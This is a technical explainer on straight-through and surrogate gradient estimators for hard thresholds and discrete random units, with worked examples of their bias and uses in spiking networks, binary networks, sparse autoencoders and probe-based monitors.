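# Straight-through and surrogate gradient estimators and the biases they introduce

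## Why does a hard threshold stop ordinary training?

A hard threshold is a function that outputs 1 when its input is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, uses how the network's error would change if each adjustable number in the network moved slightly. For almost every input, a slight change does not affect the threshold's output, so its slope is zero. Straight-through estimators and related methods, such as surrogate gradients and kernel-density approximations, replace that zero with another function. This lets training proceed, but with slopes that in general only approximate the true ones. The problem has long been known in spiking neural networks, whose units emit all-or-nothing pulses, and it also occurs in tools that researchers use to inspect and monitor language models.

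### Forward pass, backward pass, chain rule

Each round of training starts with a forward pass, in which the computer runs an example through the network layer by layer and computes the loss, a single number that measures how bad the output was. In the backward pass, it works from the loss back towards the input and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter (adjustable number). These derivatives together form the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

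The backward pass relies on the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes of successive operations. Take a network with one unit. A weight w multiplies the input x to give a pre-activation z = wx, the unit outputs s = H(z − θ), where H is the hard threshold and θ its cut-off, and the loss L depends on s. The derivative for the weight has three factors:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂s × ∂s/∂z × ∂z/∂w

*Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) describes the first factor as the unit's error and the second as the sensitivity of its output. The third is x. With a hard threshold, the second factor is 0 everywhere except at z = θ, where it is undefined. Suppose θ = 1, x = 1 and w = 0.5, and the unit should output 1. It outputs 0, so the error is large. But raising w to 0.51 leaves the output at 0 and the loss unchanged, so the derivative of zero is correct and gradient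 descent never moves w from 0.5.

In a deeper network, the threshold's zero derivative also zeroes the gradient of every parameter that affects the loss only through the threshold. Parameters between the threshold and the loss still receive ordinary gradients, so the network can appear to train while its earlier layers don't change. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021) call this the "dead neuron" problem in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*. According to Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, the threshold's flatness drove the field from hard-threshold neurons to sigmoid ones, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, when back-propagation became the standard way to compute gradients.

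### One example against the average of many

The threshold's derivative is correctly zero away from the jump, but a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes in the input. The next example shows what it leaves out.

A filter receives examples whose scores x are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It accepts those with x above θ and rejects the rest. Accepting an example gives a loss of 1 − x, and rejecting one gives a loss of 0.3. An example with x = 0.6 therefore has a loss of 0.4 while θ is below 0.6 and a loss of 0.3 once θ reaches 0.6. As a function of θ, this loss is flat except for the jump at 0.6.

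The expected loss, here the average over all examples, is

(1 − θ)²/2 + 0.3θ

and its slope is θ − 0.7. This is a smooth curve with its minimum at θ = 0.7, the point where accepting and rejecting cost the same.

| θ | Loss on the example x = 0.6 | Its slope in θ | Expected loss | Its slope in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.380 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.275 | −0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.255 | 0 |
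| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.275 | +0.2 |

The slope of the average loss comes entirely from examples whose decision changes. When θ moves from 0.50 to 0.51, 99% of the examples keep the same loss. The remaining 1%, with scores between those two values, switch from accepted, with a loss of about 0.495, to rejected, with a loss of 0.3, and the average loss falls by 0.00195. This contribution, called the boundary term, does not appear in any single example's derivative. In general, it equals the density of examples at the threshold multiplied by the change in loss when the decision on an example there changes.

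More data doesn't help either. With a thousand examples, the average loss is a staircase of about a thousand small steps. Its height closely follows the curve, but its slope doesn't, because every step is flat. *Systematically Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities* (Bangaru, Michel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an even simpler case, the fraction of the interval from 0 to 1 that lies below t. That fraction is t itself, so its derivative is 1. Standard software replaces the integral with a sum over sample points and then differentiates the sum, which gives 0. An optimiser that uses this derivative never leaves its starting value.

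The mistake is that software averages the derivatives, whereas training needs the derivative of the average, and the two can differ when the function jumps. *Distributions for Compositionally Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities* (Michel, Mu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the popular frameworks PyTorch and JAX ignore such jumps, and shows the effect on a small problem, fitting a bell curve cut off at two adjustable points to a complete bell curve. Standard differentiation moved the curve's mean towards the right value but left the cut-off points at their starting values of −1 and 4, when the best values were −10 and 10. A version that included the boundary terms moved all three parameters to their best values and reached a loss more than a thousand times lower.

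When the boundary term is missing, the computed gradient can be wrong without being zero. *Differentiable Integer Linear Programming is not Differentiable* (2026) gives the example of a function that returns a parameter u when a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 falls below u, and returns 0 otherwise. The function's average is u × u, which has slope 2u, but the average of its derivatives is u, half the correct value. This error is harder to notice than a parameter that never moves, because the result has the right sign and a plausible size.

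### What "biased" means, and biased against what

A training step estimates the true gradient from a batch of examples, or from a few draws of random noise, instead of computing the whole average. The bias of such an estimator is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true gradient. Its variance is the average squared distance of single estimates from that average. The mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance, a standard identity that Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) set out in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*.

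Bias and variance cause different problems. In *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) prefer unbiased estimators because they support guarantees that optimisation converges, and low-variance estimators because they allow larger steps and so faster training. Averaging over a larger batch reduces variance but doesn't reduce a bias that every sample shares.

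With a hard threshold, "the true gradient" in that definition could mean the gradient of any of three losses. The first is the loss on each example, with no averaging. The second is the expected loss over the data, which is the smooth curve above. The third is the expected loss over injected noise, where the designer adds a random number to the pre-activation before the comparison, so that each example crosses the threshold with a probability that varies smoothly with θ.

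For the filter at θ = 0.5 and the example x = 0.6, the slope of the example's loss is 0, while the slope of the expected loss over the data is −0.2. If the designer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the score, the filter accepts this example about 84% of the time, and the slope of its noise-averaged loss is about −0.24. Ordinary back-propagation returns 0 in every case, so it is unbiased for the first objective, wrong by 0.2 for the second and wrong by about 0.24 for the third. Whether an estimator is biased depends on the objective, so two researchers who disagree about a method's bias may have different objectives in mind.

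An estimator can be unbiased for the wrong objective. Onoda and colleagues, who work on simulated robots, define "unbiased" relative to the simulator's objective and treat the gap between simulator and real robot as a separate matter. Similarly, a network that trains with injected noise and runs without it has been optimised for conditions it will not meet. However, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that noise can also help an optimiser cross flat regions and can favour solutions that tolerate small errors.

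Suh and colleagues also show that an estimator can have zero variance and still be wrong. They take a step function with Gaussian noise on its input. The noise-averaged loss has a bell-shaped, non-zero slope, but every sampled derivative is exactly 0, so the estimator always returns 0. An estimator that uses only the values of the loss, not its derivative, is still correct on average here because some of its samples land on the far side of the jump, but it often has high variance.

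A very steep sigmoid has a derivative everywhere, so replacing the step with one removes the bias in theory, at least for the slightly smoothed loss. In practice, nearly all of the gradient sits in a narrow strip around the threshold, and most batches have no samples there. Suh and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity that equals 1/β with a small probability β and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1. If β is 0.001, a batch of 100 samples is all zeros about 90% of the time, and its measured variance is then zero too. They call this "empirical bias". A gentler sigmoid avoids this problem but gives up the hard decision, which many designs need because a unit that should be off has to output exactly 0, not a small value like 0.04.

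### Where the thresholds are in interpretability and monitoring

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 131,000 dictionary entries, or latents, on Google's Gemma 2 9B model. An encoder computes one pre-activation z per latent, an activation function decides which latents are on, and a decoder adds up their directions. Their activation function, JumpReLU, outputs z if it is above that latent's learned threshold θ and 0 if it is below. This lets the SAE discard weak, spurious activations without shrinking the strong ones. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on L0, the number of active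 latents, and θ enters both terms only through step functions. The reconstruction error still gives the encoder's weights a gradient whenever a latent is on, but it gives θ none, and the L0 penalty gives none to any parameter. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues note, though, the expected loss over the data does vary with θ, as in the filter example. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used the same design in *Gemma Scope 2*, releasing JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

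A circuit mask is a set of learned on-off switches that picks out the part of a network responsible for some behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the smallest circuits that could perform each of 20 simple Python-completion tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They gave every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's main data stream) one mask parameter and passed that parameter through a step function with its cut-off at zero. An output of 1 keeps the node, and an output of 0 freezes it at its average activation over the pretraining data. They trained the mask parameters to reduce both the task loss and the size of the circuit. Unlike in the SAE, the step function's input is the parameter itself, which doesn't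 depend on the example. Moving it from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore doesn't change the switch for any example, while moving it below zero changes the switch for all of them at once. With the other switches held fixed, the expected loss is a single step even after averaging over the data. Of the three objectives, only the one with injected noise has a useful slope.

An activation monitor reads a model's internal activations while the model runs and raises a flag when they suggest something harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These monitors are probes, small classifiers that turn the activations for a whole prompt into one score. The developers train the probe with cross-entropy, a smooth loss on the score, and then choose the alarm threshold on separate validation data by weighing false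 alarms against missed attacks. Other operators set the threshold to stay within the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, which is the form of the problem that *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies. Choosing a single threshold needs no gradient, because a developer can compute the error at every candidate value and keep the best, but nobody can search 131,000 interacting thresholds that way. In a monitor of this kind, the zero derivative becomes a problem only if someone trains the probe, or the model it monitors, through the alarm decision itself.

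## What do straight-through and surrogate gradient estimators put in its place?

A straight-through estimator (STE) leaves the forward pass alone, so the unit still outputs exactly 0 or 1. It changes only the threshold's factor in the chain rule, which becomes a chosen function of the pre-activation, the pseudo-derivative. For the one-unit network above, with g as the pseudo-derivative, the weight's gradient becomes

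∂L/∂w ≈ ∂L/∂s × g(z − θ) × x

The simplest choice is g = 1, which gives the identity STE. Researchers who train spiking networks usually call the method a surrogate gradient, and they choose a g that peaks at the threshold and decreases on both sides.

### From a lecture to a named estimator

The perceptron rule of the 1950s can be seen as an early case, but the modern version comes from *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, the slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues for Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 online lectures. Each sigmoid unit in their network output a random 0 or 1 in the forward pass, with the sigmoid's value as the probability of a 1. The backward pass ran as if the unit had output the sigmoid's value. According to the slides, the network trained considerably more slowly and did worse on the training set, but did significantly better on the test set. The slides give no figures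 and describe the result as unpublished.

Hinton presented this as a way to prevent overfitting. Its use for training hard decisions appears in a later lecture on compressing documents into codes of 30 binary digits. There, Hinton and colleagues report that Alex Krizhevsky found random binary units easier to use than the previous method, which added noise to push sigmoid units towards 0 or 1.

Bengio and colleagues named the estimator in 2013. They described it as back-propagating through the threshold as if it were the identity function, and credited Hinton's lecture 15b, although the slides for that lecture don't contain it. Their version also differs slightly from Hinton's. If the backward pass treats the unit's output as its probability p = σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, the gradient includes the sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p). Bengio and colleagues tried including this factor but got better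 results without it. The factor is at most 0.25, so omitting it makes the gradient that reaches the unit at least four times larger, and some of the improvement may come from the larger steps.

Bengio and colleagues tested the STE on a classifier of handwritten digits with 2,000 hidden units, each with a gate that was open about 10% of the time. The STE, which they called "clearly a biased estimator", had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of seven methods. An unbiased estimator, which used only the value of the loss, had an error of 1.89% and needed a learning rate for the gates 100 times smaller than for the rest of the network. However, the experiment used a single small dataset, and the gap amounts to about 50 of its 10,000 test images.

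### Two ways to write it in code

Neural-network software normally computes derivatives automatically, so the programmer has to override this at the threshold. One way is to write a custom backward rule, which pairs two functions. The forward function takes z, returns H(z − θ) and stores z for later. The backward function takes ∂L/∂s, which the software has already computed from the later layers, multiplies it by g(z − θ) and returns the product as the gradient for z. The gradient for θ is the negative of this, because raising θ has the same effect on z − θ as lowering z.

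The other way fits on one line:

y = soft + stopgrad(hard − soft)

Here "hard" is the threshold's output and "soft" is any smooth function whose slope is the desired pseudo-derivative. Stopgrad leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass and has zero derivative in the backward pass. The two soft terms cancel in the forward pass, so y equals "hard". The backward pass treats the bracket as a constant, so y has the same slope as "soft".

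For example, if θ = 1, z = 1.2 and the soft function is a sigmoid, the soft value is σ(0.2) = 0.55 and the hard value is 1. Then y = 0.55 + 0.45 = 1, with a slope of about 0.25. For the identity STE, the soft function is z itself, so y = 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, with a slope of 1.

Using the soft value in the forward pass too would make the gradient exact, but for a different network. That can be unacceptable, as Vilar and Saiz (2026) explain in *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization*. Their program simulates chemical reactions one at a time, picking each at random. A soft choice would carry out a fraction of every reaction at once and leave fractional numbers of molecules, so parameters that fit the soft simulation might fail in the exact one. They used the stopgrad form to keep the simulation exact and trained a simulated gene network with 203,796 parameters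 to classify handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. But they used soft values for the first 16 of 80 passes through the data, because single-molecule changes were too coarse to reduce the loss early in training.

### The common pseudo-derivatives

With u = z − θ for the distance from the threshold, these are the usual choices:

- Identity: g(u) = 1. Every example contributes, however far it is from the threshold.
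- Clipped identity: g(u) = 1 if |u| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the slope of "hard tanh", a straight line that goes flat at −1 and 1.
- Sigmoid derivative: g(u) = βσ(βu)(1 − σ(βu)). This is a bell of height β/4, and a larger β makes it taller and narrower.
- Fast sigmoid: g(u) = 1/(1 + β|u|)². This is a sharp peak of height 1 with long tails.
- Arctangent: g(u) = α/(2(1 + (παu/2)²)) in its usual form. This is a rounded peak of height α/2, also with long tails.
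- Rectangle: g(u) = 1/ε if |u| < ε/2, and 0 otherwise. This is a flat window of width ε around the threshold.

The clipped identity is the standard choice for binary neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) kept a real-valued copy of each weight and used only its sign in the forward pass. They added the gradient updates to this copy, so that small updates could accumulate and eventually change its sign. They found that performance was significantly worse when they did not cancel the gradient for large inputs. They also limited the stored weights to between −1 and 1, because otherwise the weights would grow very large without affecting their signs. *Hyperbolic Binary Neural Network* (2025) still gives the clipped identity for weights, but uses a polynomial-based rule for activations.

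In spiking networks, the tails matter because many units start out silent. Zenke and Ganguli (2017), in *SuperSpike*, point out that Bohte's (2011) pseudo-derivative vanished below the threshold, so a silent unit received no gradient and couldn't learn to fire. The fast sigmoid is above zero everywhere, and they could use it to train networks whose hidden units were completely silent at the start. They chose it over similar curves because it needs no exponentials and so is quick to compute. The arctangent has similar tails, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Inferring*, use it with α = 2 in spiking networks for small sensing devices. The rectangle has no tails, and the JumpReLU autoencoders use it for their thresholds.

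These functions also differ in total area. The sigmoid derivative, the arctangent and the rectangle each have an area of 1, which matches the step's rise from 0 to 1. The clipped identity has an area of 2, which matches the rise from −1 to +1 in a binary network. The fast sigmoid has an area of 2/β, so a larger β gives a smaller gradient overall. The identity has infinite area. A learning rate that works with one function may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

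### One backward pass with numbers

This example uses a network with two layers and one step unit. The first layer computes z = wx, the unit outputs s = H(z − 1), and the second layer outputs vs. Both weights start at 1. The loss on each example is half the squared difference between output and target, so ∂L/∂s = (output − target) × v. The network gets all three examples below wrong. The last three columns show each example's contribution to the gradient for w, which is ∂L/∂s × g(z − 1) × x.

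| Example | x | z − θ | Target | Output | ∂L/∂s | Identity | Rectangle, ε = 0.5 | Fast sigmoid, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.225 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.008 |
| C | 3.0 | +2.0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +3.0 | 0 | +0.007 |
| Total | | | | | | +1.7 | −1.8 | −0.226 |

The exact derivative for w is zero on every example. The gradient for v doesn't pass through the step, so it is the same in all three cases.

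The three totals differ in sign as well as size. With the identity, C dominates because its input is large, even though it is furthest from the threshold. The total is positive, so gradient descent lowers w. With the rectangle, only A contributes, and the total is negative, so w rises. With the fast sigmoid, all three examples contribute, but nearly all of the total comes from A, and it is about an eighth of the rectangle's total.

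Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and v stays fixed. With the rectangle, w goes from 1 to 1.18 in one step, which switches A on and reduces the total loss from 1.5 to 1.0. With the fast sigmoid, the same switch takes four steps. With the identity, w falls for four steps until C switches off, which also reduces the loss to 1.0. A and B then push w back up until C switches on again, so w keeps moving back and forth around 1/3. The lowest possible loss is 0.5, at any w above 2.5, where A and B are both on. Training with the rectangle never reaches it, because B is outside the rectangle's window and the gradient is zero once A is right.

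### Thresholding a number and drawing a sample

The same backward code works for both deterministic and stochastic units. A deterministic unit compares z with a fixed threshold. A stochastic unit computes a probability p from z, then draws a Bernoulli variable, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In the backward pass, the STE treats the drawn value as if it were p, so its derivative with respect to p is taken to be 1. Multiplying by the derivative of p with respect to z gives the sigmoid-derivative version. Bengio and colleagues preferred the version that omits this factor.

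In *Learning Discrete Structures for Graph Neural Networks*, Franceschi, Niepert and colleagues (2019) wanted to learn which data points in a set should be connected, so they gave every possible connection its own probability. The expected loss is smooth in those probabilities, but computing it exactly means averaging over every possible graph, which for only ten points is 2¹⁰⁰ graphs. Instead, they drew one graph at a time at random from these probabilities, computed how the loss would change with each connection, and used that as the gradient for the connection's probability. They note that this introduces a bias because setting a connection equal to its probability is not the same as drawing it.

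A stochastic unit therefore comes with its own objective, the loss averaged over the random draws, whereas the researcher has to choose one for a deterministic unit. This difference may not be visible in the code. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (Gygax and Zenke, 2024) compares a unit with a fixed threshold to one with a noisy threshold. Both can use the same pseudo-derivative at the same pre-activation, but their outputs generally differ, so the errors passed back from the loss and the resulting weight updates differ too. Courbariaux and colleagues also used one backward rule for both kinds of unit, and mostly chose the deterministic kind because random bits are harder to generate in hardware.

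### Choosing among several options

Some units choose one of several options, for example which word to output next. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, extended the method to this case. Suppose the options have probabilities π₁ to πₖ. For each option, the computer draws a number U evenly between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise g = −log(−log U), which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. It then picks the option with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ. This procedure picks each option with exactly its intended probability, but picking the largest is another hard decision with no useful slope. The soft version replaces it with

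yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The yᵢ are positive and sum to 1, and the temperature τ controls how close they are to a single choice. In the straight-through version, the forward pass uses the hard choice and the backward pass uses the slope of y, computed with the same noise. As *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) notes, τ then affects the gradient but not the forward pass.

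For example, three options might have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and noise values 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.49, −0.20 and −1.91, so the hard choice is the second option. At τ = 1, the soft values are 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09. At τ = 0.1, they are 0.05, 0.95 and 0.00, much closer to the hard choice.

*Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a smaller τ lowers bias but raises variance. The variance rises because the slope of yᵢ with respect to log πᵢ is yᵢ(1 − yᵢ)/τ. At τ = 0.1, this slope is close to zero on draws with a clear winner but reaches 2.5 when two options nearly tie, so a few draws supply most of the gradient. Lowering τ doesn't remove all the bias, because the backward pass still uses the loss's slope at the hard outputs, and that slope can differ from the actual change in loss between options.

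The temperature τ varies widely in practice. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) lowers it from 1 to 0.5 during training. Vilar and Saiz lower it from 2.0 to 0.2 for their digit classifier but fix it at 0.000003 for a small genetic oscillator, where they rely on many parallel simulations to average out the variance. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) covers the same technique for simulations of many interacting individuals, whose random choices are the discrete events.

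Keeping the hard choice in the forward pass during training can also reduce accuracy. Jang and colleagues trained a model of digit images with 20 ten-way choices and tested every version with hard choices. The version trained with soft values throughout had a loss of 101.5, lower than the straight-through Gumbel-softmax (107.8) and the ordinary STE (110.9).

The table lists the main members of the family and where researchers most often use them.

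| Forward function | Pseudo-derivative | Free parameter | Usual field of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step, or random 0 or 1 | Identity | None | Gates, learned graph connections |
| Sign (−1 or +1) | Clipped identity | Clipping range, usually 1 | Binary neural networks |
| Step, or random 0 or 1 | Sigmoid derivative | Steepness β | Random binary units, spiking networks |
| Step | Fast sigmoid | Steepness β | Spiking networks |
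| Step | Arctangent | Scale α | Spiking networks |
| Step | Rectangle | Width ε | Spiking networks, JumpReLU autoencoders |
| Random choice of one option from k | Slope of the Gumbel-softmax | Temperature τ | Models with categorical latent variables, simulations with discrete events |

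## How wrong is the gradient when the threshold is random?

A unit that outputs a random 0 or 1 has a well-defined true gradient: the gradient of the average loss over its draws. For a single unit, this gradient is simple to derive, and so is the STE's error. The error depends on how the loss curves between 0 and 1 and can be large enough to send training in the wrong direction.

### A single unit

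Let b be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let f(b) be the loss. The expected loss is p f(1) + (1 − p) f(0), which is a straight line in p with slope

f(1) − f(0)

The STE instead returns f′(b), the slope of the loss at whichever value came up. Its average over many draws is

p f′(1) + (1 − p) f′(0)

If the network computes p from a pre-activation, the chain rule multiplies both expressions by the same factor, so the comparison doesn't change.

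A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and derivatives at one point, connects the two. Expanding from 0 gives f(1) − f(0) = f′(0) + f″(0)/2 + …, and expanding from 1 gives f(1) − f(0) = f′(1) − f″(1)/2 + …, where f″ is the curvature. If f is a straight line, the curvature is zero and the STE is exact on every draw. If f has a constant curvature c, the estimate is off by −c/2 when b = 0 and by +c/2 when b = 1, so its average error is

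c(p − ½)

The two errors cancel at p = ½ and cancel least when p is near 0 or 1, where the unit almost always outputs the same value.

If the loss is f(b) = (b − 0.45)², for example, it equals 0.2025 when the unit is off and 0.3025 when it is on. The true derivative is therefore +0.10 for every p, and the best p is 0. The slopes of f at b = 0 and b = 1 are −0.9 and +1.1, so the STE's average is 1.1p − 0.9(1 − p), or 2(p − 0.45).

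| p | Expected loss | True derivative | STE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2125 | +0.10 | −0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.2325 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.2475 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.2525 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.2825 | +0.10 | +0.70 |

The STE gradient has the wrong sign when p is below 0.45, so gradient descent raises p when it should lower it. When p is above 0.45, the sign is right, but the size is right only at p = 0.5. From any starting point, p moves to 0.45 and stays near it, where the expected loss is 22% above the minimum.

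The STE comes to rest at the minimum of f itself. In this example, it follows the slope of (p − 0.45)², which is the loss of a unit that outputs the fraction p instead of a random 0 or 1. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimator as replacing the average loss with the loss at the average output. The true expected loss is (p − 0.45)² + p(1 − p). The STE leaves out the second term, which is the variance of the unit's output.

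The size of the bias also depends on the formula used for the loss. Since b² = b when b is 0 or 1, the same loss can be written as 0.1b + 0.2025, which is linear, and the STE is exact for it. Gourevitch and colleagues point out that the true gradient depends only on the loss at the discrete values, whereas these estimators differentiate one of the many continuous functions that pass through those values. In a neural network, the later layers determine that function, so the designer can rarely choose a convenient one.

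When Bengio and colleagues named the estimator, they remarked that it has the right sign for a single layer, though not necessarily through several. That isn't always true even for one unit, as the example shows. If the loss only rises or only falls between 0 and 1, then f′(0), f′(1) and f(1) − f(0) all have the same sign, so the STE has the right sign for every p. If f′(0) and f′(1) have opposite signs, the STE has the wrong sign over some range of p. With a squared error, this happens whenever the ideal output is strictly between 0 and 1, except at ½, where the true derivative is zero. The STE always has the right sign for the unit's own response, since raising the pre-activation never makes a 1 less likely.

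### When the update ranks the options wrongly

In the quadratic example, the STE at least minimises a function that has the correct loss at 0 and at 1. In *AAC*, Le and Ngo (2026) constructed a case where it doesn't. Their program speeds up route-finding by storing the distances from a few landmarks to every place on a map. If a landmark is 3 km from one place and 1 km from another, the two places must be at least 2 km apart. The search is faster when these lower bounds are higher, so the program learns which landmarks to keep.

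In their example, the difference between the two distances is 2 for landmark A and −1 for landmark B. The bounds are the absolute values, 2 and 1, so A is the better choice. A relaxed version gives A the weight p and B the weight 1 − p, so the bound is |2p − (1 − p)| = |3p − 1|. At p = 0.4 this has a slope of +3, so p should rise. But the forward pass uses argmax, which picks B because it has the larger weight. The backward pass then differentiates the absolute value at −1, where its slope is negative, and returns −3. Training therefore lowers p and moves away from the better landmark.

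The selection here involves no noise, so the +3 is the slope of the relaxed bound, not of an average over random picks. Picking at random doesn't solve the problem. If the program picked A with probability p, the expected bound would be 1 + p, with slope +1, but the STE's average would be 6p − 3. That average is −0.6 at p = 0.4 and has the wrong sign for every p below ½.

Le and Ngo also prove that no continuous extension of the objective has the argmax update as its derivative. The update is −3 when p is below ½ and +3 when p is above it, so it integrates to zero between p = 0 and p = 1. Any function that matches the true bounds at both ends must rise by 1, from B's bound to A's, so its slope must integrate to 1. The update is instead the slope of 3|p − ½|, which has the same value for both landmarks. Training therefore keeps whichever landmark it favoured at the start.

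Across 19 combinations of graph and memory limit, their straight-through selector averaged 95.1% of a simple greedy search's test objective. SIMPLE, another gradient estimator for choosing subsets, averaged 96.7%, and a method with exact gradients averaged 99.5%. In all 19 combinations, the straight-through selector led to slower searches than a standard rule that spreads landmarks out without learning. However, the selector was trained with Gumbel noise, and the methods differ in other ways, so the STE's bias may explain only part of the gap.

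### Straight-through as a smoothed jump

*Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) derives the STE from an unbiased method. To draw b, the computer picks a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if U is at least 1 − p. Suppose p = 0.6 and the draw gives 0. If p rises by a tiny amount ε, the cut-off falls by ε, and the draw becomes 1 with probability ε/(1 − p), or 2.5ε. A draw that gave 1 stays at 1.

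Their "stochastic derivative" records the ordinary derivative, the rate of such jumps (here 2.5) and the value after the jump (here 1). The program computes the final result with both the actual and the alternative value, then multiplies the difference by the rate. For the single unit, this gives (f(1) − f(0))/(1 − p) when b = 0 and zero when b = 1, which averages to the true derivative. The estimate has low variance because the two runs share their random numbers. For a count of successes in n trials, the variance grows in proportion to n, compared with n³ for the standard estimator that uses only the loss's value.

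This method has to work forwards from one parameter at a time, whereas back-propagation handles every parameter in a single backward pass. Arya and colleagues therefore also define a smoothed version, which replaces a jump of 1 that has probability 2.5ε with a deterministic shift of 2.5ε. The shift has an ordinary derivative, so it can be used in the chain rule.

For an increase in p, the smoothed derivative is 1/(1 − p) when b = 0 and zero when b = 1. For a decrease, it is 1/p when b = 1 and zero when b = 0. Both are valid, and so is any mixture whose weights add up to 1. Weighting the increase by 1 − p and the decrease by p gives exactly 1 on every draw, which is the STE. (The formula in the paper's appendix has these two weights swapped.) The STE is therefore one of many valid choices for a binary unit. For some other distributions, such as the Poisson, no fixed mixture gives a constant.

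Smoothing is exact only if the rest of the program is linear between the values that the jump connects, but it need not be linear everywhere. Arya and colleagues cube a geometric random variable, the number of failures before the first success when each trial succeeds with probability 0.01. Half of its values lie between 28 and 137, a range over which the cube is far from linear. But each jump connects only neighbouring values, such as 80 and 81, and the bias is below 0.5%. A binary unit takes only the values 0 and 1, so its jump always covers the whole range.

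In a chain of random units, bias can enter at every step, even when the final loss is linear. Suppose a second unit is 1 with probability σ(4b − 2), and the loss is the second unit's output. Switching b from 0 to 1 raises that probability from 0.12 to 0.88, so the true derivative is 0.76. The STE, using the sigmoid's slope as its pseudo-derivative, returns 0.42. Adding a third unit of the same kind makes the true derivative 0.58 and the estimate 0.18. With a weaker connection, σ(0.4b − 0.2), the two-unit chain has almost no bias. Its true derivative is 0.0997 and the estimate is 0.0990. The STE should therefore work better in wide layers, where each unit has a small effect on the next layer. The same reasoning applies to spiking networks with noise.

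### Estimators with no bias

The best-known unbiased estimator is REINFORCE, also called the likelihood-ratio or score-function estimator. It multiplies the loss by the derivative of the log-probability of the draw, so it doesn't need the slope of the loss. For the single unit, this gives f(1)/p when b = 1 and −f(0)/(1 − p) when b = 0, which averages to f(1) − f(0).

The weakness of the score-function estimator is its variance. Adding a constant to the loss leaves the true gradient unchanged but can make each single-sample estimate larger. Subtracting a suitable baseline from the loss fixes this, and for one unit the ideal baseline removes all the variance. In a network, the loss depends on every random unit, so each unit's estimate also contains noise from the others.

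MuProp, from Gu, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *MuProp*, reduces the variance by using the loss's slope as well. It first runs the network without noise, passing on average outputs instead of random draws, and takes a linear approximation of the loss around that run. Ordinary back-propagation gives the exact gradient of the linear part, and REINFORCE handles only what is left over:

[f(b) − f(m) − f′(m)(b − m)] × d log P(b)/dp + f′(m)

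Here m is the average output and P(b) is the probability of the value drawn. MuProp requires a second pass through the network. Gu and colleagues tested it on predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. With three layers of random units, the test loss was 100.6 for REINFORCE with several variance reductions, 57.2 for the better version of MuProp and 54.4 for the STE. The STE had the lowest loss here despite its bias, but they report that MuProp did significantly better than the STE on certain other tasks.

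REBAR instead uses a soft Gumbel-softmax version of each hard choice, whose loss is usually close to that of the hard choice. It subtracts the REINFORCE estimate for the soft loss, which cancels much of the noise, then adds back a low-variance estimate of the same quantity so that the average stays correct. This requires the loss at the hard choice and at two soft ones. RELAX is similar but learns the function that it subtracts. According to Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach (2020), in *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks*, both methods need a separate pass for each layer of random units, so their computation grows with the square of the depth. As of 2020, nobody had used them on stochastic binary networks with more than two such layers.

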